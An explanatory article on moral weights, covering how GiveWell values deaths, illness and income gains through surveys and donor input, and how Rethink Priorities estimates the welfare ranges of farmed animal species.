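# Moral weights at GiveWell and Rethink Priorities

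## What moral weights are and how GiveWell calculates with them

A moral weight is a number that converts one kind of good into another. The term has two senses in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. GiveWell, which researches global health and poverty programmes and directs donations to them, assigns moral weights to outcomes, such as averting a child's death. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, assigns them to species, to measure how much one chicken or pig counts compared with one human.

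GiveWell's numbers influence where a good deal of money goes. In *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell expects its grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that one large funder, Coefficient Giving, has committed $4.5 billion over three years.

### A donor with $10,000

The donor in GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* has found three effective programmes. By GiveWell's very rough estimates, $10,000 could do one of the following:

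- double what about 15 very poor people consume for one year, through cash transfers
- correct clubfoot, a condition present from birth that causes pain and limits movement, in eight children
- prevent two children from dying of malaria

If the donor picks malaria, that choice treats averting two deaths as worth at least 15 doublings of consumption, so averting one death is worth at least 7.5 doublings. It also treats one death as at least as bad as four cases of clubfoot. A donor who picks cash values averting a death at 7.5 doublings or less, and both choices imply these values even if the donor never thought of a number.

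The development economist Esther Duflo once declined to rank bed nets against cash because doing so would require a judgement about the importance of making people healthy versus letting them buy a roof. "And that's one I'm not prepared to make," she said. GiveWell (2017) quoted her and replied that the judgement is unavoidable, since anyone who gives to one charity rather than another already uses moral weights, whether or not they state them. That seems right about donors, though a researcher can measure what nets and cash each achieve and leave the ranking to somebody else.

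### Weights on outcomes and weights on individuals

GiveWell's moral weights compare things that happen to people, such as a death, a disability or a higher income, while Rethink Priorities' weights compare the individuals themselves. Rethink Priorities bases its weights on the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given time, relative to a human's. It also uses "moral weight" in GiveWell's sense when it describes a tool that combines several people's views on GiveWell's projects.

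The two senses can end up in a single list. SoGive (2021), a British charity evaluator, took the median of its analysts' judgements and arrived at these equivalents for one life saved:

- 110 years of doubled consumption
- 30 years of averted depression
- 750 years of averted chicken suffering

Dividing through makes one year of human depression equal to 25 years of chicken suffering. The 25 combines a judgement about outcomes (how bad a chicken's conditions are compared with depression) with a judgement about individuals (how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's). Someone could reject the 25 because they disagree with either judgement.

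### The units

GiveWell compares programmes by cost-effectiveness analysis, which means estimating how much good a programme does per dollar. Researchers first estimate how many outcomes of each kind the money buys. They multiply each number by its moral weight, add the products and divide by the cost:

value per dollar = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + …) ÷ cost

The n's are matters of evidence, such as how many children die of malaria without treatment. The w's are the moral weights.

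GiveWell's unit of value is the doubling of one person's consumption for one year. GiveWell counts doublings rather than dollars because the same sum matters far more to a poor person than to a rich one. In its spreadsheets, GiveWell assigns 1.44 units of value to each one-unit increase in the natural log of consumption, so a doubling is worth 1 unit and a 50% rise is worth about 0.58.

Health already has a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. The years lost to death are life expectancy minus age at death. In GiveWell's examples, a baby boy who dies at birth with a life expectancy of 80 loses 80 years, and a woman who dies at 45 with a life expectancy of 83 loses 38. The loss from illness is measured in years lived with disability (YLDs), which weight each year of illness by its severity, from 0 for full health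 to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Ten years with a condition of severity 0.4 equal four YLDs.

GiveWell (2020) gave several reasons for not using DALYs for everything, and the decisive one is that DALYs don't count income. A cash transfer that doubles a family's consumption but doesn't change its health averts zero DALYs. DALYs also leave out relief from grief and whatever contraception adds to wellbeing beyond health. They give no weight to stillbirths, and they rank deaths strictly by the years remaining, so a newborn's death always counts for more than a five-year-old's. Many people, including GiveWell's staff and donors, think the five-year-old's death is worse. GiveWell therefore keeps the YLD for illness and uses its own values for deaths.

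### The current values

GiveWell (2025) assigns 1 unit to a doubling of consumption, 2.3 units to averting one YLD, and between 12 and 134 units to averting a death after birth, depending on age. The ratio of roughly 100 to 1 between averting a death and doubling consumption originally came from surveys of people in Ghana and Kenya and of GiveWell's own staff. A later donor survey had the most influence on how the weights vary by age.

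| Death averted | Units |
|---|---|
| Stillbirth | 33 |
| Newborn | 84 |
| Age 1 to 4 | 127 |
| Age 5 to 9 | 134 |
| Age 20 to 24 | 118 |
| Age 40 to 44 | 86 |
| Age 60 to 64 | 40 |
| Over 80 | 12 |

Under these values, a newborn's death counts about as much as a forty-year-old's, and a five-year-old's death counts about eleven times as much as the death of someone over 80.

The weights appear not to have changed in 2026. GiveWell (2026) still defined a doubling of consumption as 1 unit when it updated an account of its cost-effectiveness methods in September, and the research plans in its *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) don't include revising the weights.

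### Two worked examples

GiveWell illustrates the method with two simplified programmes. One provides malaria medicine and averts 100 deaths at an average age of one:

100 deaths × 127 = 12,700 units

The other corrects 100 cases of clubfoot in both feet, with benefits that last 50 years. GiveWell takes a severity of 0.237 from a condition it considers comparable:

100 cases × 0.237 × 50 years × 2.3 ≈ 2,725 units

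The malaria programme would do 4.7 times as much good if the two programmes cost the same per child, but they don't. In the donor's case, $10,000 pays for either eight clubfoot corrections or averting two deaths. By the same calculation, the eight corrections are worth about 218 units, averting two deaths about 254, and the 15 doublings of consumption 15.

So cash loses by a wide margin, and only a very different weight on preventing deaths would change that. Malaria and clubfoot are much closer. Clubfoot would come out ahead if the weight per YLD were 2.7 instead of 2.3, and in 2019 GiveWell's weight was 3.3. These results shouldn't decide a real donation, since the full models discount future benefits and add others, such as the higher incomes of children who escape malaria. But the choice of weight can matter more than small refinements in the evidence.

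### Where the 2.3 comes from

GiveWell derived its value for a year of disability from its values for averting deaths, rather than by asking people how bad such a year is. For each age, it divided the value of averting a death by the average number of years remaining to get a value per year of life, then averaged the results. For example, averting a death at 45 has a weight of 76, which is 2.0 units for each of the 38 years remaining.

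The calculation leaves out everyone under ten. A newborn's death has a weight of 84, and with 80 years remaining that is only about 1 unit per year. GiveWell's values for young children are low compared with the time they have left: by years remaining alone, a one-year-old's death would outrank a five-year-old's, whereas GiveWell puts the five-year-old higher. Including these ages would have dragged the average down for a reason that has nothing to do with illness. (The 2020 description differs slightly. There, GiveWell divided the average value of a death over the age of ten by the average years remaining, which is not quite the same operation, but the figure is again 2.3.)

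Because the derivation leaves out young children, averting a year of full-severity illness in a small child oddly counts for more (2.3 units) than a year of life gained by preventing a newborn's death (about 1 unit). Before discounting, a condition of severity 0.46 that lasts from birth to age 80 would count as much as the newborn's death. Any error in the rate between deaths and consumption also affects the 2.3. If GiveWell halved its values for deaths, the same derivation would halve the value of a YLD.

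### From units to "times cash"

A figure like 0.02 units per dollar is hard to interpret by itself, so GiveWell reports multiples of a benchmark. Until November 2025, the benchmark was the cash transfers of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households money without conditions. A rating of "10x cash" meant that GiveWell estimated a programme did ten times as much good per dollar as those transfers. Then new research led GiveWell to rate GiveDirectly's programme three to four times higher than before.

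GiveWell now uses a fixed benchmark instead: the cost of doubling consumption for a person who lives on $2.15 a day. This comes to about 0.003 units per dollar, or some $330 per doubling, close to the old value, so that old and new multiples remain comparable. (The donor's 15 doublings for $10,000 imply a cost twice as high. That was a rougher estimate.)

GiveWell funds a programme only if it reaches a minimum multiple of the benchmark. GiveWell (2025) set this minimum at 8 in November 2025, and it has been 6 since May 2026. A programme at 7 times the benchmark would therefore have fallen short in late 2025 but would pass now, even with the same moral weights. The minimum depends partly on how much money GiveWell expects to have.

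The real models follow the same steps as the simplified examples, with more of them. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* traces $1 million spent in Burkina Faso on preventive medicine for young children in the malaria season:

- At $5.69 per child, the money reaches 176,000 children.
- Without the medicine, 0.67% of them would die in a year from malaria and associated causes, and 70% of those deaths fall in the season.
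- The medicine prevents 79% of the deaths in the season, which leaves about 650 deaths averted at roughly $1,500 each.
- Each death counts 116 units, an average over the ages at which children under five die of malaria.

The product is about 76,000 units before GiveWell's further adjustments, about 25 times what the benchmark would yield. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program*, $1 million to GiveDirectly produces 5,736 units from the recipients' own consumption. Effects on child mortality and neighbours' incomes add to this figure.

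The malaria calculation has several uncertain inputs besides the weight of 116. Varying only the death rate across GiveWell's plausible range, from 0.31% to 0.95%, produces final estimates between 8 and 25 times the benchmark.

### What happens if income counts double

GiveWell has published its own test of how much its comparisons between programmes depend on the weight of consumption relative to averting deaths. It starts with a life-saving programme that is 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and an income programme that is 6 times as cost-effective, then doubles the weight on consumption.

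The income programme produces only consumption, so its value doubles, to 12. The value of the life-saving programme rises by about 20%, because children who escape disease tend to develop better and earn more as adults. This implies that about 2 of its original 10 came from later income and 8 from deaths averted. Doubling only the income part gives 8 + 4 = 12. The two programmes are now equally good, whereas the income programme 

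previously looked 40% worse.

The test holds the value of cash fixed, which GiveWell acknowledges is a simplification. Cash transfers also work by raising consumption, so doubling the weight on consumption ought to double the yardstick as well:

| | Original weights | Consumption doubled, cash fixed | Consumption doubled, cash doubled too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving programme | 10 | 12 | 6 |
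| Income programme | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The two programmes tie either way, but the simplification hides how they tie. If the value of cash is held fixed, the income programme appears to rise. If the value of cash is doubled as well, the income programme stays where it was and the life-saving programme falls. The same would happen under the current benchmark, which is itself a doubling of consumption. A funder who kept the bar at the same multiple would therefore make different decisions under the two conventions, so the ranking of the programmes is the part of the test to rely on.

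GiveWell has since adopted a rule close to this test. In a podcast episode recorded in June 2025, it announced a separate threshold for programmes that raise incomes. These programmes qualify if they would look as cost-effective as GiveWell's standard recommendations to a donor who values income gains twice as much as GiveWell does.

GiveWell's income portfolio is still small. In the 2026 episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, its chief executive Elie Hassenfeld put the portfolio at about $20 million for the year, around 2% of expected grants. He said moral weights play "a major role" in how GiveWell ranks income programmes against health programmes. But he also gave practical reasons for the focus on health, saying that a measles vaccine works the same way in Nigeria as in Kenya and that a malaria test is easier to read than a change in household income.

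## Where GiveWell's weights come from and the objections to them

In its early years, GiveWell tried to avoid setting moral weights. In 2008 it listed outcomes such as life-years saved and cases of extreme suffering prevented, and hoped to find the most cost-effective programmes for each. GiveWell wrote, "We prefer to leave major judgment calls to our donors when practical." Later it expressed many programmes in "lives saved equivalents", but it had no consistent way to convert cash transfers into that measure.

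By 2017 any GiveWell employee could submit a set of weights, and GiveWell used the median. Some employees built small models of life expectancy, grief and how far a child has developed as a person, while others started from the figures governments use. In August 2019 the median weights were about 47 doublings of consumption for the death of a child under five and 85 for the death of anyone older, so the typical employee thought an older person's death was nearly twice as bad as a small child's.

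By contrast, GiveWell (2017) found that most analyses by governments and health organisations gave a child's death one to two times the weight of an adult's. On the present scale, GiveWell's best guess at these organisations' weights comes to 93 for a child under five and 75 for an older person. But most of the research behind such figures comes from rich countries, and nobody knew how well it applied to people living on about a dollar a day. GiveWell's staff didn't know much about those people's lives either, and the staff median could change whenever someone joined or left.

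### The 2019 survey in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a development research organisation, to ask people in extreme poverty. Between May and September 2019, IDinsight interviewed 1,820 of them in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents consumed about $300 worth of goods a year on average, and fewer than half could read and write. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two kinds of question.

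In one question, the interviewer described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over the next ten years and a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. The interviewer then asked how much of their own money respondents would pay for the medicine, in instalments over the ten years. Parents also answered for one of their children.

In the other, respondents chose between two programmes as if they were deciding for the community. For example, programme A saves six children under five and gives $1,000 each to five families, while programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers varied the number of transfers, and if a respondent kept choosing the same programme, they raised the number to 1,000 and then to 10,000, for a total of $10 million. In a separate set of choices, respondents chose between saving people of different ages, such as 300 children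 under five and 500 people aged 19 to 40.

### From $204 to a moral weight

On average, respondents would pay about $204 for the medicine for a child under five. Suppose 200 parents each pay that amount. With the risk down by 5 in 1,000, they can expect one fewer death among their 200 children, and together they have paid about $40,800. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life:

$204 ÷ 0.005 ≈ $40,800

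IDinsight converted dollars into doublings by dividing by $286, the yearly consumption of a typical recipient of GiveDirectly's cash transfers and so roughly the cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year. The unrounded $40,763 comes to 143 doublings. In the community choices, IDinsight's statistical model valued a child's life at about 91 transfers of $1,000, or $91,049, which comes to 318 doublings.

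| Source of the weight | Death under 5 | Death at 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Willingness to pay for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Community choices | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

Dividing by $286 is a rough conversion, which GiveWell said at the time it hadn't vetted. It treats every dollar as 1/286 of a doubling. On the logarithmic scale in GiveWell's own spreadsheets, each of the first few dollars a poor person gives up counts for more than that, and the same $204 would imply a weight of a little over 200.

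*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, gives higher dollar figures because it adjusts for the lower prices in both countries. Its $93,029 for a child under five is based on the same answers as GiveWell's $40,763.

### How far to trust the answers

The medicine question only works if people understand small probabilities. Interviewers asked which of two roads is riskier, one with a 1 in 100 chance of death or one with a 2 in 1,000 chance. Only 34% answered correctly the first time, though over 90% did after up to two explanations. IDinsight based its estimates on the 62% of respondents who passed a set of easier questions, which didn't include the one about roads.

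People should also pay about twice as much for twice the protection. Redfern and colleagues found that respondents who first heard about a reduction of 10 in 1,000 offered only about 50% more than those who first heard about 5 in 1,000. When the same person priced both reductions, they offered nearly twice as much for the larger one. So people seem able to scale up a price once they have named one, but the price they start from is partly arbitrary.

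The result was more extreme in an earlier field test with 94 people, who would pay only about twice as much for a vaccine 30 times as effective. Taken literally, their answers imply a value of life about 15 times lower for the larger reduction in risk. IDinsight chose a reduction of 5 in 1,000 to match other studies, and GiveWell acknowledges that a much larger reduction would probably have produced a much lower value of life.

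The community choices avoid small probabilities, but 38% of respondents were never-switchers, who chose the life-saving programme however much cash the alternative offered. Their answers put no upper limit on the value of a life, so the average depends heavily on how the model handles them. Another 8% always chose cash, and the remaining 54% switched at some point.

The results for the two countries show how much this matters. In Ghana, 52% of respondents never switched and the central estimate was $200,877 per life, compared with 24% and $14,499 in Kenya. Dividing by $286 gives about 700 doublings in Ghana and 51 in Kenya, both with standard errors larger than the estimates. The figure of 318 is therefore a poor guide to views in either country. The Kenyan figure is close to the value GiveWell's staff had given all along.

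Some respondents who never switched told interviewers that life is sacred and can't be compared with cash. Others, according to Redfern and colleagues, doubted that the cash would reach people or that they would spend it well, which is a view about aid programmes rather than the value of life. Respondents may also have worried about looking callous. Among those who did switch, about half switched at or below $30,000 per life, which is roughly 105 doublings.

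The age comparisons went wrong in a similar way. With the life of a child under five set at 1, the model's estimates were 0.11 for someone aged 19 to 40 and minus 0.71 for someone over 40. The negative value arose because many respondents chose the younger group every time. Nobody in the interviews argued that older people's lives were bad. Redfern and colleagues don't take the negative value literally, but they think the strong preference for saving the young is real.

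People's actual spending suggests lower values. GiveWell notes that poor households usually pay little for preventive medicine, though they may underestimate how well it works. Surveys in Tanzania and Burkina Faso, however, found about the same value for a year of life, relative to income, as this one did. They used a similar method, so they may share its faults. This survey gives some reason to think that the staff's 47 was too low, but very little reason to prefer 143 to, say, 80 or 250.

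### Settling on 100

In November 2019 GiveWell set the weight of any death, child or adult, at 100. It cited the survey and separate arguments for putting more weight on health as reasons to raise the value. It treated all ages equally because many people would find that reasonable, and it used round numbers to show how imprecise its weights were.

The figure of 100 is lower than all four of the survey's headline estimates. GiveWell raised its weights partly because of the survey, but used its own judgement to set the final values. The change more than doubled the weight on a young child's death, although GiveWell said it had no major effect on its recommended split of money among charities that year.

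### Seventy donors and the age curve

GiveWell couldn't use a single weight of 100 to compare a newborn with a toddler, which matters for programmes that prevent deaths in infancy. IDinsight hadn't asked about newborns, and its finer age data made little sense. Seven- and eight-year-olds received far higher values than six- and nine-year-olds, probably because the samples were so small.

In 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save at different ages. It then blended three curves:

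- 60% from the donors' answers
- 30% from years of life lost, as in the DALY
- 10% from the 2018 weights of one employee, James Snowden, whose values were near the staff median

GiveWell gave the donors the most weight because it found their curve the most plausible, and because only the donors had distinguished deaths just after birth from deaths at age one. For stillbirths it used the donors' answers alone. It then scaled the whole curve so that the average of two values, for a malaria death under five and a malaria death at five or over, stayed at 100. The two values came to 116.9 and 83.1. (They no longer average 100, because in 2021 GiveWell adopted newer data on the ages at which people die of malaria.)

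### Did donors' values displace those of the poor?

GiveWell never asked the donors to compare deaths with income, and it carried over the rate of 100 from the year before. Critics who cite the 60% as evidence that GiveWell replaced the values of poor people with those of rich donors are therefore wrong about how it weighs deaths against income. Following the survey more closely would have made cash programmes look worse, because the survey's headline estimates are all above 100. The Kenyan choices could support the view that GiveWell undervalues income, but the survey as a whole does not.

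The critics have a better case on age. GiveWell didn't use the answers from Ghana and Kenya directly in the curve. It used years of life lost as a proxy for them, because the two looked broadly similar, and the other 70% of the weight comes from donors and staff. The donors were mostly men, and GiveWell doubts that the group was diverse in race, income or country of origin. In the community choices, respondents valued a small child about nine times as much as an adult under 40, whereas GiveWell's current weights for a toddler and a 20-year-old are nearly equal. But when the same respondents priced medicine, they valued small children only about 1.2 times as much as adults, so it isn't obvious which answers GiveWell should have followed.

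The age curve also matters less than the rate between deaths and income. The 2020 weights made GiveWell's main life-saving charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to cash. The earlier move from 47 to 100 was far larger, and the survey did have some influence on it.

People also disagree about whether recipients' values should decide the weights at all. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that those values should have real influence, because whoever sets the priorities holds the power. It suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world, but a foundation that reads its recipients' answers and then picks a lower number is democratic only in a loose sense. IDinsight also ran the surveys, so it isn't neutral.

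GiveWell would like to base the weights on recipients' preferences but sees reasons not to defer to them completely. People may misjudge what would make their lives go better. Some answers also rest on moral views that a funder might reject, such as the view that no amount of money can compare with a life. GiveWell called values above $10 million "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence to support it".

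Even with a better survey, someone would have to decide how to combine the respondents' answers. If a never-switcher means what they say, any finite weight overrides their view, and an infinite weight would override the views of the majority, who were willing to trade or always chose cash.

### The 2025 pilots

In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to look for better methods. GiveWell forecast a 70% chance that the grant's pilots would lead it to fund a full survey by the end of the year, but only a 15% chance that such a survey, if funded, would change the value of averting a young child's death relative to doubling consumption by more than half (*IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*).

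IDinsight started with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March, and ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India, in May and June. It tried several techniques:

- "teach-backs", in which respondents explain the question in their own words, and scales on which they rate how certain they are
- "cheap talk", a script warning that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act
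- extra time to think
- inferred valuation, which asks what other people would choose
- the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted

None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child, almost the same share as six years earlier. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* recommends going back to the 2019 protocol of asking people what they would pay.

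The pilots also covered anaemia and contraception, and these results cast some doubt on the never-switchers' answers. Many respondents wouldn't name any number of cash transfers that outweighed reducing anaemia in children, and nearly everyone refused to trade when the choice involved a young woman's access to family planning. Belief in the sanctity of life can hardly explain these refusals. People may refuse because the format requires them to take something away from somebody, in which case part of the 38% in 2019 also came from the format. This explanation is a guess, and IDinsight treats the new results as preliminary.

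GiveWell does not appear to have announced a full follow-up survey, and the grant page records no outcome for the 70% forecast. After the pilots, IDinsight wrote that GiveWell "is preparing to collect additional data on these preferences in upcoming surveys". This could mean adding a few questions to other studies. GiveWell is also reviewing research on what people and governments actually spend money on.

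### Measuring life satisfaction instead

The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, objects to relying on preferences at all. It argues that people are bad at predicting how events will make them feel and overrate whatever is easy to picture, but can more easily report how they feel now. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) therefore values outcomes in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a 0–10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year.

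For consumption, it used trials of GiveDirectly's transfers in Kenya. Recipients' life satisfaction rose by roughly half a point at first, and in the model this gain shrinks by about a third each year, a rate based on only four data points. With effects on the rest of the household included, doubling one person's consumption for a year produces about 1.5 WELLBYs.

The value of averting a death depends on why death is bad. On deprivationism, it is bad because of the good life that the person misses:

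WELLBYs lost = (expected life satisfaction − neutral point) × years remaining

The neutral point is the level of satisfaction at which living is no better than not existing. The institute gives the example of a four-year-old who dies but would otherwise have lived to 66 with a satisfaction of 4. If the neutral point is 2, the loss is (4 − 2) × 62 = 124 WELLBYs.

The time-relative interest account (TRIA) discounts this loss according to how weakly a young child is connected to their future self. The institute's version multiplies the loss by a factor that rises linearly from 0 shortly before birth to 1 at some age between 10 and 21. If that age is 16, the factor for a four-year-old is about a quarter, and the loss in the example drops from 124 to about 32.

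By the institute's full estimates, averting the death of a child under five is worth 154 doublings of consumption on deprivationism and 33 on TRIA. GiveWell's 100 falls between the two. GiveWell's age curve also looks like a compromise, since it gives less weight to a newborn than to a five-year-old, as TRIA does and deprivationism doesn't. On the Epicurean view that death is not bad for the person who dies, only the family's grief would count, which the institute puts at about 6 WELLBYs, or about four doublings.

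The WELLBY method has its own weakness, the neutral point. The institute used a range from 0.05 to 2.5, based partly on two surveys of fewer than 100 people each. In the four-year-old's case, lowering the neutral point from 2 to 0.56, the figure from IDinsight's respondents, raises the loss from 124 to 213. Keeping the neutral point at 2 but lowering expected satisfaction from 4 to 2.3, the average among IDinsight's Kenyan respondents, cuts the loss to 19. These changes are as large as anything in the preference surveys. The institute offered its estimate to demonstrate that the method could work, and the estimate does that, but it doesn't show that 100 is wrong.

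### GiveWell's reply

GiveWell tried the method in 2023 on StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy. It estimated that StrongMinds produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 and that insecticide-treated nets against malaria produce 70. By this estimate, the kind of programme GiveWell favours is about four times as cost-effective, even when measured in the critics' unit.

That lead may depend on the theory of death. In the Happier Lives Institute's model, switching from deprivationism to TRIA cuts the value of averting a young child's death by a factor of about five. If nearly all of the nets' figure of 70 comes from averting young children's deaths, valued under deprivationism, the same switch would reduce it to about 14, slightly below StrongMinds. Comparing therapy with nets also doesn't test the exchange rate between averting deaths and raising incomes, since neither programme mainly raises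 incomes.

GiveWell concedes a good deal to its critics. It says its approach grew out of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments "rather than being grounded in a clear rationale". It hasn't reviewed the growing research on the value of a statistical life in poorer countries, and it doesn't model grief separately. When a physician raised the issue of grief in the comments on GiveWell's blog, GiveWell replied that people may already include it in their stated preferences, but that it is hard to know what they take into account.

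GiveWell also accepts that some of its donors, staff and recipients value income more than its weights imply, which is part of why it has expanded its research on income programmes. Donors who disagree with GiveWell's default ratio of 100 can enter their own in an online tool and see how GiveWell's top charities compare. For these donors, GiveWell has partly returned to its 2008 position.

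## How Rethink Priorities estimates the welfare ranges of animals

Rethink Priorities cannot ask animals what they would choose, as GiveWell could with people in Ghana and Kenya, so it looks for indirect evidence of how intensely animals can feel. Its Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species.

### From a welfare range to a moral weight

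Suppose a human's welfare can vary from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5. The human's range is 100 and the chicken's is 10, so the chicken's welfare range relative to a human's is 0.1. It would also be 0.1 if the chicken's welfare could vary from −9 to 1, meaning it could suffer more than it could enjoy itself.

This number can be used as a moral weight under two assumptions, hedonism and unitarianism. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, so the range depends only on how intense an animal's best and worst feelings can be. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, so welfare doesn't count for less just because the animal is a chicken. Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book* that without these assumptions, the ranges only estimate how intense an animal's feelings can be, relative to a human's.

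Rethink Priorities sets the top of the human scale at the average welfare of a person in full health rather than the greatest pleasure a person could feel. This lets it convert its results into DALYs.

### Why 0.33 doesn't make three chickens equal to one person

The project's median estimate for chickens is 0.332, and it is tempting to conclude that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities rejects this reading because a welfare range describes a single moment, and humans live much longer than chickens. To compare whole lives, it uses a second quantity:

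capacity for welfare = welfare range × lifespan

An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a capacity for welfare of 5. A human has a range of 1, so one who lives for 80 years has a capacity of 80, which is 16 times as much.

On the project's assumptions, however, an hour of the worst suffering possible for three chickens matters about as much as an hour of the worst suffering possible for one person. Rethink Priorities also thinks whole-life comparisons rarely matter in practice, because funders usually choose between reducing animal suffering and helping people who already exist.

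The 0.332 also includes a discount for the possibility that chickens are not sentient, meaning that they have no experiences that feel good or bad. The median probability that they are sentient is 0.90. Dividing 0.332 by 0.90 gives a welfare range of roughly 0.37 for a sentient chicken.

### Ninety traits in eleven species

No instrument measures the intensity of an animal's pain, so the team started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* describes three such theories. Feelings may represent how good or bad something is for an organism's survival and reproduction, let the organism compare options on a common scale, or help it learn from experience.

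If any of these theories is right, animals that represent more, decide in more complex ways or learn more flexibly might also have a wider range of feeling. The team therefore chose over 90 proxies, observable traits that it treated as evidence about the intensity of an animal's experiences. They include parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning (the ability to switch to a new response when the old one stops earning a reward).

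Researchers then searched the literature on each trait in each species, usually spending one to three hours on each trait-species pair. If nobody had studied the trait in that species, they looked for studies of the species' family and then its order. They marked each trait "likely no", "lean no", "unknown", "lean yes" or "likely yes" for each species.

Rethink Priorities' reviewers had difficulty applying the same standard to every species. They first gave honeybees a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C) and pigs a "lean no". The team later found that the reviewers had held the two animals to different standards, and it changed the pigs' rating to "lean yes".

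### Nine models and two adjustments

The team then turned these judgements into numbers, using a method Duffy describes in detail in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. For a trait marked "likely yes", a program picks a probability between 75% and 100%, then uses it to decide at random whether the animal has the trait. It does the same for every other trait and adds up the results, giving five times the weight to traits the team was most confident about. It then divides the animal's score by that of a human, who is assumed to have every trait. The program repeats this process 10,000 times.

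Eight models use the trait scores in different ways, which the *Moral Weight Explainer* lists:

- Three simply add up traits: all of them, all except the social ones, or only those the team was most confident about.
- Two cube the total, so that an animal with half the human score gets 0.125 instead of 0.5.
- One emphasises traits related to pleasure and pain.
- One compares cognitive traits with traits related to feeling, after John Stuart Mill's idea of higher and lower pleasures.
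- The "undiluted experience" model does the reverse and favours animals with strong feelings and little cognition, since thinking may soften a feeling.

A ninth model ignores the traits and uses only the number of neurons. Each of the nine gets the same weight.

The team dropped four other models. It left out the equality model, which gives every species the same welfare range, because critics could have accused the team of biasing the results in favour of animals. It dropped a quantitative model because too much data was missing, and the grouped-proxy and JND models because they needed assumptions beyond those of the project.

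The first adjustment is for the rate of experience. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, and they may fit more experience into each second. The team put the chance that this matters at 28%, so the adjustment would raise the estimate for an animal with twice the human flicker rate by about 28%.

The second adjustment multiplies the result by the probability that the animal is sentient. To get this probability, the team started from estimates that three researchers made in 2019. The team raised the estimates for animals that have more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans do, and lowered them for animals that have fewer. The 2019 estimates didn't cover salmon or carp, so the team gave both fish the starting probabilities for crabs.

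### The estimates

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.97 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.90 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.42 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.33 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.31 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.04 |

Bees have a higher median welfare range than salmon, which Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. It kept the result because it knew no non-arbitrary way to correct it. The order can be explained using the last column. Dividing each median by the probability of sentience gives about 0.17 for both animals, so bees rank higher only because Rethink Priorities gave salmon the same probability of sentience as crabs. If it had given salmon the same probability as chickens, the salmon median would be around 0.15, twice that of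 bees.

The interval for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.869, a factor of more than 400. The low end comes almost entirely from the neuron model. One ninth of the simulated values are the chicken's share of human neurons, about 0.0024, so the 5th percentile falls there. Without that model, Duffy's interval is 0.086 to 0.892. Values above 1 come from the undiluted-experience model and the flicker adjustment.

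So the intervals are wide largely because the models disagree, and further studies of chickens would not narrow them much. The intervals also depend on the general method being sound, as Duffy points out. If counting traits is a poor way to measure intensity, the true value could easily lie outside the intervals.

Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders and has more confidence in some rougher statements. Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of each other, and 70% confident that no farmed vertebrate has more than twice the range of another. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the table, where the figure for pigs is nine times the figure for salmon. Differences in the probability of sentience account for a factor of three, and Rethink Priorities suspects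 that the rest is largely due to a lack of research on fish.

### The revised estimates

In 2024 the team published *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book edited by Fischer, which replaced the nine models with three. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) summarises them. An additive model counts 48 traits and has a weight of 60%. A neurophysiological model has a weight of 30% and combines the number of neurons, the number in certain brain structures and their density. The equality model, which the team had previously dropped, has the remaining 10%.

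| Species | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Book mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.190 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

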